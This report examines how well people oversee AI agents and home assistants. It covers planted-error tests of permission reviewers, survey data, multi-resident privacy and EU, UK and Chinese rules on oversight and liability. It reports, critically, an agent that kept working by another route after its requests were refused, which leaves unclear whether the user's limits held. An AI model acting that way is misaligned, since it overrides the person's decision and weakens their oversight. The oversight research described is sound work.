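The longest turns may be too long for anyone to watch closely. Half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds, but by early January one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes in late September and well beyond Bainbridge's half-hour. People were also less involved in complex tasks, where errors are probably hardest to see. In agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. It considers both figures upper limits.

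Claude Code provided some of the supervision itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions help when the agent is unsure, but it won't stop to ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise.

### One dangerous command

To measure how many errors people catch, researchers have to plant errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only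 the text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers caught.

With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. The conditions of the test matter more. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people might read more carefully when a command could delete a year of their work. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomised how late the dangerous request appeared. If it didn't, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent may partly reflect differences between people with short and long sessions. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review badly, because it sells Claude Code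 and published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated checker.

People at home may catch more errors than the testers did, or fewer. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, and can face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. A family that approves a few pharmacy orders a week won't face fifty requests in one sitting. "Children's painkiller, double strength" is also easier to understand than a line of code. But the testers were professionals whose work involved reading such lines, and even early in a session they missed about five dangerous commands out of six. Fatigue can't explain those early misses, so reducing the number of requests may not solve the problem.

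It isn't clear how many testers read the command and trusted the agent anyway (automation bias) and how many never read it (inattention). Tracking testers' eyes, or asking them afterwards what the request had said, could have separated the two.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 per cent were harmless.

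In general,

share refused = h × c + (1 − h) × r,

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches, and r is the share of harmless ones that the reviewer refuses. Very different reviewers can have the same refusal rate. Suppose there are 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
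|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches everything but is overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |

The company's records look the same for the last two reviewers, although one stops every harmful action and the other stops almost none. The company can tell them apart only by planting errors or by later checking what they approved. If the second reviewer caught harmful requests only as often as Anthropic's testers did, fewer than two of the 30 refusals would prevent harm.

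The same caution applies to plans. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which may well be true, since a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts. But a plan also contains more for people to object to. Someone might reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or because it made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing.

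Users' settings are better evidence that they don't want to review every action. By June 2026, 62 per cent had either clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in that mode. About 43 per cent of people who used the command-line version had a standing rule that allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A family could make the same mistake by creating a rule like "always allow orders from this pharmacy" to avoid confirming hay fever tablets, because the rule would also cover the double-strength painkiller.

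### What people say they check

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they decide and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The participants volunteered and described their own behaviour, so the results show what people believe or are willing to admit about what they do.

Only 47.7 per cent of respondents said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent approve by default. Most try to save their attention for requests that look risky. More than three quarters check more carefully when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it depends on recognising a risky request at a glance, so a dangerous command that resembles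 the previous 50 would get through.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they stopped caring because the requests started to look alike. Deadlines had a similar effect. Another interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. Even so, 70.1 per cent of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions. These respondents may be more careful than Anthropic's testers, but the gap between that figure and 13.6 per cent is a good reason not to rely on people's own accounts.

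Refusing a request doesn't always resolve the problem either. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, a parent who rejects a double-strength painkiller from one pharmacy doesn't want the agent to buy it from another.

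They also warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. An assistant that learns from behaviour might take 50 quick taps on "yes" as a sign that the family is happy for it to stop asking, when they may only have been tired of the question.

### Does skill decline after AI arrives?

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system.

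Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without AI after its introduction. The difference of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

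The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Critics pointed to workload. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and doctors who do many more examinations in the same time may find less in each. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it seems long enough for them to get used to waiting for a marker on the screen.

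A randomised trial could separate these explanations by giving AI to some doctors and not others, keeping their workloads similar, and then testing everyone without it. Until then, the study is a reason for hospitals to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI made them worse. The evidence is weaker still for household tasks such as managing a medicine cabinet, because few people have measured how well parents do them, whereas the doctors' skill had already been measured.

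### Fewer and larger decisions

The testers' early misses suggest that people would still overlook most errors if they were asked to review less often to keep them attentive. Asking less often would, however, save time and attention.

Replacing many small requests with one plan might work better, because a plan shows how the steps fit together. A parent who sees "order the usual painkiller and request the inhaler" can notice that the blood pressure tablets are missing, which they couldn't tell from any single request. But an approved plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. For example, the pharmacy might substitute a different strength, which the plan doesn't cover.

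An agent could therefore ask for approval of its plan, and again at a few points while carrying it out. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Jieyu Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, by which time an early mistake may have ruined the later steps. However, people who prefer an arrangement don't necessarily catch more errors with it.

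Writing rules in advance worked less well than expected in another experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe. Ting Yan had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Most of the rules told the agent to ask, so the same people still had to make the decisions during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules are more likely to help if they refuse something outright. If ordinary software enforces it, "never order a different strength" doesn't depend on a tired parent's judgment the way "ask me about a change of strength" does.

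### Actions that people can undo

Making actions reversible reduces the harm of an error that goes uncaught. In Horvitz's framework, this lets the assistant act more often without asking and save its questions for irreversible actions, which may be rare. Anthropic estimated that actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8 per cent of the actions of agents built on its models. An agent that asked only before those would ask eight questions in 1,000 actions.

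The estimate comes from a language model's reading of individual actions. Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file. Homes probably have a larger share of irreversible actions, such as unlocking the door for a burglar or giving someone a dose of medicine.

Reversing an error also depends on someone noticing it in time. A family may not notice the wrong painkiller until a child needs it, after the pharmacy has stopped accepting returns. One option is to hold each order for a day and send the family a short message about anything that differs from last time. Suppose ten orders in 1,000 are wrong. If parents who approve each order catch only 13.6 per cent of the wrong ones, the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, between eight and nine of the ten will go through. The delay stops more errors if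 the family notices a larger share in time to cancel, and nobody has to approve the 990 correct orders. It doesn't suit urgent orders, such as an inhaler somebody needs today.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests state whether the person can undo an action, and how. An agent could ask for a second confirmation before any action that can't be undone. This should help people tell important requests from routine ones, as long as developers don't attach the warning to everything.

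Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways also applies here, because people can't reverse an error they can't see. The heating agent with the weak radiator could report that it now needs two radiators to do the work of one, so the family would learn about the fault while the house was still warm.

### Practice without the assistant

If an assistant rarely asks for help, the person it asks will be out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators seldom intervene. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible.

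A hospital that schedules some colonoscopies without AI keeps its doctors in practice, but if the AI does improve detection, the doctors may miss more growths in those patients. It might be better for doctors to practise on recorded examinations, where a missed adenoma harms nobody. At home, practice mostly takes time. A parent could order the medicines by hand every third month, which would also show whether the agent's list still matches what the family takes.

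Practice mainly helps people take over from the assistant, and it probably does little to keep them attentive after fifty requests. It also isn't worthwhile for every task. If the heating agent fails, most people can still turn a dial, and a cold evening while they relearn how is tolerable. Practice makes more sense where someone may have to take over quickly and a mistake could hurt them, as with medicines.

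Another way to keep people alert would be to plant occasional errors. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a machine's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the machine. A harmless test that people are told about immediately afterwards, like the altered text in Anthropic's experiment, might avoid some of that distrust. But a family would probably not tolerate a medicine agent that kept testing them for long.

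What people practise matters too. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Operators cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended practising general ways of solving problems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises specialists for treating variability in human behaviour as a weakness to control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. A parent who has ordered the medicines by hand a few times may know that the pharmacist can suggest a substitute, that the surgery's phone line opens at eight, and that a neighbour's child uses the same inhaler.

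## Whose judgement counts when several people share a space?

When a parent approves a pharmacy order, it affects other people in the home too. A teenager, a grandmother and a weekday cleaner may all share the same space and sensors, but assistants built on language models are usually designed for one user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard format for passing a conversation to a model has a single "user" role for everything a human says. If a mother asks for hay fever tablets and her son adds "and a games controller", the model may receive both as one customer's order.

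Chen and colleagues found 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026, with 118 cases in which such an assistant created a risk by involving other people. Only six cases were set in households or families, compared with 31 in companies and other organisations. About a fifth of the people drawn in never operated the assistant. The share is probably higher in homes, where a camera records everyone who walks past it.

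### The installer, the passengers and the nanny

Researchers call the people who install devices and choose the settings "pilot users", and those who have to live with the result "passenger users". *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of Taiwanese families, uses this distinction to explain why control at home is uneven. Visitors and neighbours have even less say, and *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) notes that privacy policies rarely explain what happens to their data.

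Some domestic workers spend whole days in homes where their employers have cameras. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK. One described a camera that detected crying and turned towards her while she was holding the baby. Workers feared that employers would use crying alerts to judge how quickly they responded. Some also valued cameras as evidence in a dispute. The researchers didn't interview employers or inspect devices, so the study is better evidence of how workers experience monitoring than of what the devices record.

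In May 2026, Google announced that its home assistant could use a saved fact such as "our nanny's name is Alice" to answer the question "When did the nanny come home?" (Google, 2026). This is helpful to the parent, but it makes the assistant more like a supervisor to Alice, who may not know that it has her name.

### Who can command, look and switch off

Google divides the people in a home into Admins and Members. An Admin can add and remove people, including other Admins, and see the history of every camera and lock. A Member gets basic controls, and an Admin decides whether to add access to settings or to the history. The table applies to a home where one person set everything up and is the only Admin.

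| Conflict | Who can give commands | Who can see the history | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who want different settings | Anyone the speaker hears, for basic controls | The Admin, and Members the Admin allows | The Admin in the app, or anyone who can reach the plug |
| Parents and a teenager | Both, within the parents' limits | The parents, and the teenager if they allow it | The parents, or the teenager by unplugging it |
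| Relatives and an older person | The older person by voice, a relative from anywhere | Often only the relative | The relative, or the older person if they know how |
| A controlling partner and the other partner | Both, in principle | The controlling partner | Both, but the other partner may be punished for it |

### Residents who want different settings

Suppose one resident wants the living room at 19 degrees and the other wants 22. The heating controller from the 1990s balanced energy against discomfort, but with two people someone must also decide how much each person's discomfort counts. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the preferred temperature, and energy costs nothing, the best setting is a weighted average:

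setting = (w₁ × 19 + w₂ × 22) ÷ (w₁ + w₂).

If both residents' preferences count equally, the average is 20.5 degrees. But an agent that learns from past adjustments may give more weight to whoever makes more of them. If the resident with the app makes three times as many adjustments as the other, the average becomes 19.75 degrees, although nobody decided that this resident's preference should count three times as much.

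*Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) describes the design of a shared household agent. One participant wanted to lock settings so that a sister couldn't change them, which would settle disagreements in favour of whoever set the lock first. The finished prototype received a satisfaction score of 4.2 out of 5 from 36 users, who liked how it handled conflicts, but the score doesn't measure whether the same person kept giving way.

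Often the dispute is over who runs the system. One worker interviewed by He and colleagues said that their father had bought the family's cameras and was the only administrator, because he saw himself as head of the household. Only he could delete or share the recordings. In many of the workers' own homes, men managed devices that collected data about women.

### Parents and teenagers

Google gives children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, Member accounts with no access to settings or history. An older teenager can have an ordinary Member account, but a parent who is the Admin still decides whether the teenager can see the history. Google's cameras can start an automation when they recognise a particular person getting out of a car, so a parent could use the hall lights to signal that a teenager has come home late.

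*Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) describes both what children can gain and what they lose from such monitoring. Location watches, cameras and alerts let some parents follow from farther away or leave a child alone for a limited time. Some children turned away from cameras, covered the lens or resisted being watched near the bathroom. Covering the lens may be the only privacy control available to someone without an account, and it works only if the parents recognise it as a refusal.

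The parents often limited monitoring to certain times, places or purposes, but made the final decision themselves when they thought the danger was high. Their reasons included wandering, traffic and a child's inability to seek help. These reasons are much weaker for most 16-year-olds, so the study is only indirect evidence about teenagers and shouldn't be used to justify filming them.

Parents sometimes delegate monitoring to an employee. Some of the domestic workers had to check what children, mostly aged 6 to 12, asked a smart speaker. One felt that this intruded on both her and the child.

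### Relatives who watch an older person

A camera meant for one older person also records the rest of the family. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a relative of a man with mild cognitive impairment described a camera the community had installed to stop the man getting lost. It covered the living room and recorded everyone's daily life. Another participant had put a camera in his mother's room and felt uncomfortable when he saw her changing clothes. He could close the app, but she may not have known when he was looking.

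Agreement given once, at installation, is particularly weak when the person has dementia. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a review of studies, reports that people can forget why they agreed to monitoring, become anxious about being watched, and disable or destroy the equipment. They may still have clear opinions about it. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, a man with dementia said that being tracked by a camera that recognises emotions would make him want to go somewhere else. A relative can ask again every few weeks whether the person still agrees and, if a camera is unplugged, consider whether the person was objecting before assuming a fault.

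A shortage of nurses gives hospitals and nursing homes another reason to monitor. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* describes the gradual arrival of pressure-sensitive mattresses and radar or laser sensors. These reveal less than video, and a mattress has the further advantage of sensing only the person in the bed, whereas a room sensor may also pick up visitors.

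### A partner who uses devices to control

Sharing tools are designed for residents who basically trust each other. In an abusive relationship, the same tools let one partner watch the other. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) summarises earlier research on surveillance methods, which include shared accounts, monitoring the home router and hidden recorders. One survey of online shops found over 2,000 devices that could be used to spy on a partner, many advertised for that purpose.

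Ordinary surveys probably miss many threats from within the household. *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) reports that none of its interviewees mentioned such threats, and cautions that people at risk are less likely to volunteer for such studies. A finding that residents are comfortable with their devices is therefore weak evidence about homes where someone is afraid of another resident.

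Features that suit flatmates can be dangerous when one partner is abusive. Google notifies people when an Admin removes them from a home, so a woman who removes an abusive partner also alerts him. If he set up the locks, thermostat and cameras and then leaves the home in the app, she loses access to them. If he is the only Admin, she can't remove him.

A camera can also lead directly to violence. One of the domestic workers said an employer saw on camera that a colleague was using her phone, then slapped the colleague and demanded to check the phone. When the employer later asked for the worker's own phone, she handed it over immediately. An off-switch would not have protected her, because she couldn't have used it safely.

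### How the protections fail

Voice recognition is supposed to keep one resident's calendar private from another, but Google warns that a device may mistake someone else's voice for the owner's and give that person the owner's information. Amazon's devices can tell residents apart by voice only if the company keeps recordings of them speaking. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, if a customer chooses not to save any recordings, the company deletes the account's voice IDs and the feature stops working. To recognize residents' faces, Amazon also has to turn images of them into numerical descriptions.

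Separate accounts work only if the product supports them. Alexa+ doesn't let a household switch between accounts. One of Amazon's three suggested arrangements is to register every device under one person's account and give the others profiles. This is easy to set up, but the account holder can review the recordings. According to customer reviews analysed in *LLM-Powered Analysis of IoT User Reviews* (2026), many security cameras have no separate permissions, so families share a login and the owner can't easily limit what each person sees.

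Guests have even less protection. When a Google speaker doesn't recognise a voice, it may store the guest's requests in the owner's account, where the owner can read them. Guest Mode deletes them automatically, but the guest has to know it exists, and anyone in the room can turn it off by voice.

Physical switches are the most dependable option because they don't need to identify anybody. The button on an Echo turns on a red light and cuts power to the microphones for everyone, including a grandmother who relies on her voice to call for help. The light reassures a visitor, but it also lets a controlling partner see that someone has pressed the button. Manufacturers can also remove choices. The Independent reports that Amazon has withdrawn a setting that kept recordings on the device for some Echo models.

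### What an assistant can infer about people who never spoke to it

Suppose a man asks his assistant to leave wine off the shopping list whenever his brother visits, and to book the brother a taxi to a church hall every Tuesday evening. A language model could infer that the brother is recovering from alcoholism, but he might just as easily dislike wine and sing in a choir. Either way, the brother has no account where he could find or correct the inference. Even account holders find this hard. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) struggled to manage information that a model had inferred without being told.

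The guess can then reach other people without anyone stating it. If a friend invites both brothers to dinner, the assistant might reply that Tuesday is difficult and ask for a restaurant without a bar. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for such leaks, where a well-meaning recipient can work out something sensitive from an ordinary reply. It counts an implied disclosure as a privacy violation, just like a stated one, because the recipient can't be made to forget it.

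Deleting the original recording may leave all of this in place. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) traces how a fact can spread when software summarises a conversation, converts the summary into numbers for searching, and adds the result to a profile. The fact may also be in the model's weights, or the agent may find it again through a tool. In this example, the taxi bookings would still be in the calendar. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested agents' memory systems with requests to forget particular information and found that the information could still be retrieved afterwards.

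One remedy is to record where each memory came from. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes tracking which messages derive from which, so that deleting one also deletes its descendants. This works well for a summary of a single conversation, but it is harder to apply to a conclusion drawn from 20 shopping lists, because the other 19 may still support that conclusion after the man deletes one.

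Companies promise less than this. After a customer deletes voice recordings and transcripts, Amazon may keep records of the actions Alexa took and the products the customer searched for, and continue using systems already trained on the deleted data. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* gives a default storage period of 18 months and says the company uses the activity to train generative models. Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* says Alexa+ users can't delete their history by voice and need the app or the account settings, so the brother, or a nanny who has left the job, has to ask the account holder. One of the domestic workers found a previous worker's name still stored in an employer's speaker and wondered what it would keep about her.

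### Older people who live with an assistant

When an older person lives alone, it is clearer who the user is, and companionship may matter more to them than control of the lights. In the longest of these trials, *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, women with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis used RoBoHoN, Sharp's small talking robot. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* summarises several others.

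| Robot | Participants | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBoHoN | 5 women aged 85 to 90 | 18 months | No consistent gain on psychological scales; four wanted to keep using it |
| AI care robot | 60 people living alone, half of them with the robot | 2 months | Less isolation, loneliness and depression than in the control group |
| LOVOT | 15 single older adults | Repeated sessions | Loneliness and quality of life improved, but there was no control group |

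The second trial is the best evidence of a benefit, but it lasted only two months, so novelty could explain some of it. The five women enjoyed talking to their robot over a much longer period, but their scores didn't clearly change, though five people are too few to rule out a change. These results concern mood and company rather than independence. The women could operate the robot with only occasional help, but that doesn't show that it helped them cook, wash or stay in their own homes.

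It is also unclear why people stop using these systems. In interviews in London and Osaka, 25 people liked the idea of a companion robot based on a language model, but worried about slow replies, awkward turn-taking, shallow conversation, privacy and the loss of human contact. Any of these could lead someone to stop using a robot, but the interviews don't show why actual owners stopped. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) may eventually provide better evidence. Its researchers are putting Echo Dots with a language model into assisted-living apartments and logging how residents use them, but the study is still at an early stage.

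*Beyond Companionship* (2025), which examines robotic pets that relatives can move and speak through remotely, recommends studies that follow people long enough to record the contacts they miss or refuse. It also recommends giving the person in the room immediate control over the pet. A daughter could still call through the robot, but her mother could pause it or keep it out of the bedroom without asking her.

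## Who must keep the last word by law, and who answers for harm?

A company that makes a robotic pet can decide whether to include a pause button, but EU law will soon require that people be able to stop and overrule some AI systems. Most household assistants fall outside that law, so makers and families will usually decide who has the last word. If an assistant causes harm, the person who approved its action may share the liability, but that approval doesn't automatically release the assistant's maker.

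Suppose a mother at work gets a message from the family's assistant that Maria, their cleaner, is at the front door. She taps "approve" and the door unlocks. But the camera software has mistaken a stranger for Maria. He pushes past the grandmother, who falls and breaks her wrist, and he leaves with a laptop.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendments, lists what the people assigned to this job must be able to do:

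- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 requires people to supervise the system, but not to work with it as partners. They must be able to override it, which gives them the last word in the ordinary sense, but they don't have to approve every action. The controls must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so an agent that works alone until someone interrupts it could comply.

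Even a stop button can be complicated, because the safe state depends on the situation. A locked front door is safe when a stranger is outside, but not when the kitchen is on fire.

The item on automation bias is the weakest. A maker has to help people stay aware of this bias, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. Professional testers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands, so a warning in the manual might raise awareness without much reducing such approvals. The requirement that oversight be effective gives regulators some basis to ask for better evidence, such as a test with planted errors.

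Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may act on such an identification only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. Under this rule, the mother in the example would have needed a colleague to check the picture too.

She has no such duty, because the Act's duties for users don't apply to people who use a system for purely personal purposes. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, but a family with the same system doesn't have to assign anyone or use the controls that the maker would have to build in.

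### Why most home assistants fall outside it

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain why most smart appliances are not high-risk. An AI system built into a regulated product is high-risk only if it is either a safety component or a regulated product in its own right, and if the law on that product also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

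A safety component is a part meant to prevent harm, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. Under the guidelines, software that learns a household's habits and adjusts the heating schedule isn't a safety component if a failure would only cause discomfort or a higher bill. Software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently may be one if a failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. The heating agent that warms a bedroom before someone comes home is therefore outside Article 14, unless its failure could put somebody in danger.

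The door lock comes closer to falling under the rules on oversight. In a footnote, the guidelines name smart door locks among the household products that might count as safety components, particularly where children or vulnerable people live. But a wireless lock would probably still fail the other condition, because EU law on radio equipment lets manufacturers assess the safety of their own products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, also rules out counting an outside assessment that the law requires only for other reasons, such as radio interference. The Act therefore has a serious weakness for homes, since a lock could be dangerous enough to count as a safety component and still fall outside the rules on oversight.

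The European Commission also describes a route to high-risk status based on how a system is used, whatever the product. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including emotion recognition and remote identification of people by their bodies or faces. A companion robot that recognises emotions could therefore be high-risk even if it never endangers anybody. The Act exempts software that only verifies that a person is who they claim to be, for example to let them into a building. A door camera that compares everyone on the path with saved faces does more than that, so its maker may have to treat it as high-risk.

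An agent that only orders medicines is probably outside both routes, although one that recommended doses might count as a medical device.

Some of this may change, because the guidelines are a draft. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that businesses could suggest changes until 23 July. It adds that the Commission reads the condition about outside assessment broadly, so the condition covers more products than many businesses had assumed. For example, a product can count even if its maker is allowed to skip outside assessment by following official standards.

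Parliament and the Council moved the other way on safety components. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Omnibus, systems meant solely for things like user assistance, automation or convenience don't have a "safety function". Companies advertise home assistants mostly for these uses. But a company can't avoid the Act just by calling its product convenient, because a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

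### The dates, and the rules for robots

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products.

| Date | What changes in the EU |
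|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 applies to the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 applies to high-risk AI in regulated products, and equivalent rules for machinery are due |

Older models can stay outside the new rules for much longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a camera before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A family could therefore buy a new camera in 2029 that never had to meet those requirements.

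Robots fall under separate rules because the Omnibus removed machinery from the list of products to which Article 14 applies directly. Instead, the European Parliament and Council require the Commission to add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's section on high-risk systems, including human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation itself starts earlier, on 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). It already contains rules for mobile machines that work without an operator's constant involvement. Where such a machine needs a supervisor, that person must receive information from it remotely and be able to stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while this supervisory function is off. The supervisor's job is much narrower than that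 of the remote operators who steer cleaning robots through people's homes.

The Regulation clearly covers factory robots, but it excludes many electrical household appliances, which have their own safety laws. It isn't clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as such an appliance. The manufacturer's classification could determine whether the new AI requirements for machinery apply to the robot.

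### When the driver becomes a user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes a person's legal role more clearly than any of these EU laws. Once the government has authorised a car's self-driving feature and someone has switched it on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and generally can't be prosecuted for how the car then drives. If the car runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation has to answer to the regulator.

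The user-in-charge keeps the duties that don't depend on steering. They must make sure the car is insured and roadworthy and that children wear seat belts. They can stop watching the road, but they must stay awake and fit to drive because the car may signal them to take over. The car must give them enough time to do so, but their protection ends when that time runs out, whether or not they have taken the wheel.

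Some vehicles won't need a user-in-charge. Everyone inside will be a passenger, and a licensed operator, whose staff may be miles away, will be responsible for overseeing the journey.

Compensation works differently from criminal liability. If an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, an earlier law, passed in 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victim, who doesn't have to prove what failed in the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

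The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how it works. The system's strength is that a company has to accept responsibility before the person can give any up. The Act also bans companies from marketing a car as self-driving without authorisation, which should make drivers less likely to stop watching a car that still needs supervision.

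No similar law covers homes. If one did, the maker of the door assistant would answer for recognising visitors, while the mother would have to keep the list of permitted visitors up to date and respond properly to warnings. She could still overrule the system, but she wouldn't be responsible for catching its mistakes every time the bell rang.

### China's proposal for humanoid robots

China's industry ministry has started work on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. It announced the proposal on 2 December 2026 and opened it to comment from 3 to 9 December. *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (Global Times, 2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the standard would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Each robot would have a unique, tamper-proof identifier.

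The proposal is mostly about emotional dependence. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots as long as they are on, and could not encourage users to become dependent on them. Users could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, and would have to explicitly confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand. These rules would give the person the last word over the relationship as well as over the machine's movements. EU product safety rules do little for someone whose robot works perfectly but discourages them from seeing their friends.

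These are plans for a standard, so nobody has to follow them yet. The standard is one of nine the ministry wants to develop, each with 18 months for drafting, according to 72news's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). The finished text may not appear until mid-2028. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) adds that robots would have to remind users periodically that they're dealing with a machine, and that makers couldn't put basic companionship functions behind a paywall.

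The identifier would help an injured person find out who made a robot, but not who should pay. That would depend on how the standard and Chinese liability law divide responsibility between, for example, a manufacturer and the operator of a cleaning service.

### Who has to pay

In the EU, a person injured by an assistant can rely on the new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product, whether it is built into a device or runs on a server. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still cover products that reached the market on or before that date.

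The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it.

Proving a defect in a neural network would be very difficult for most families. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

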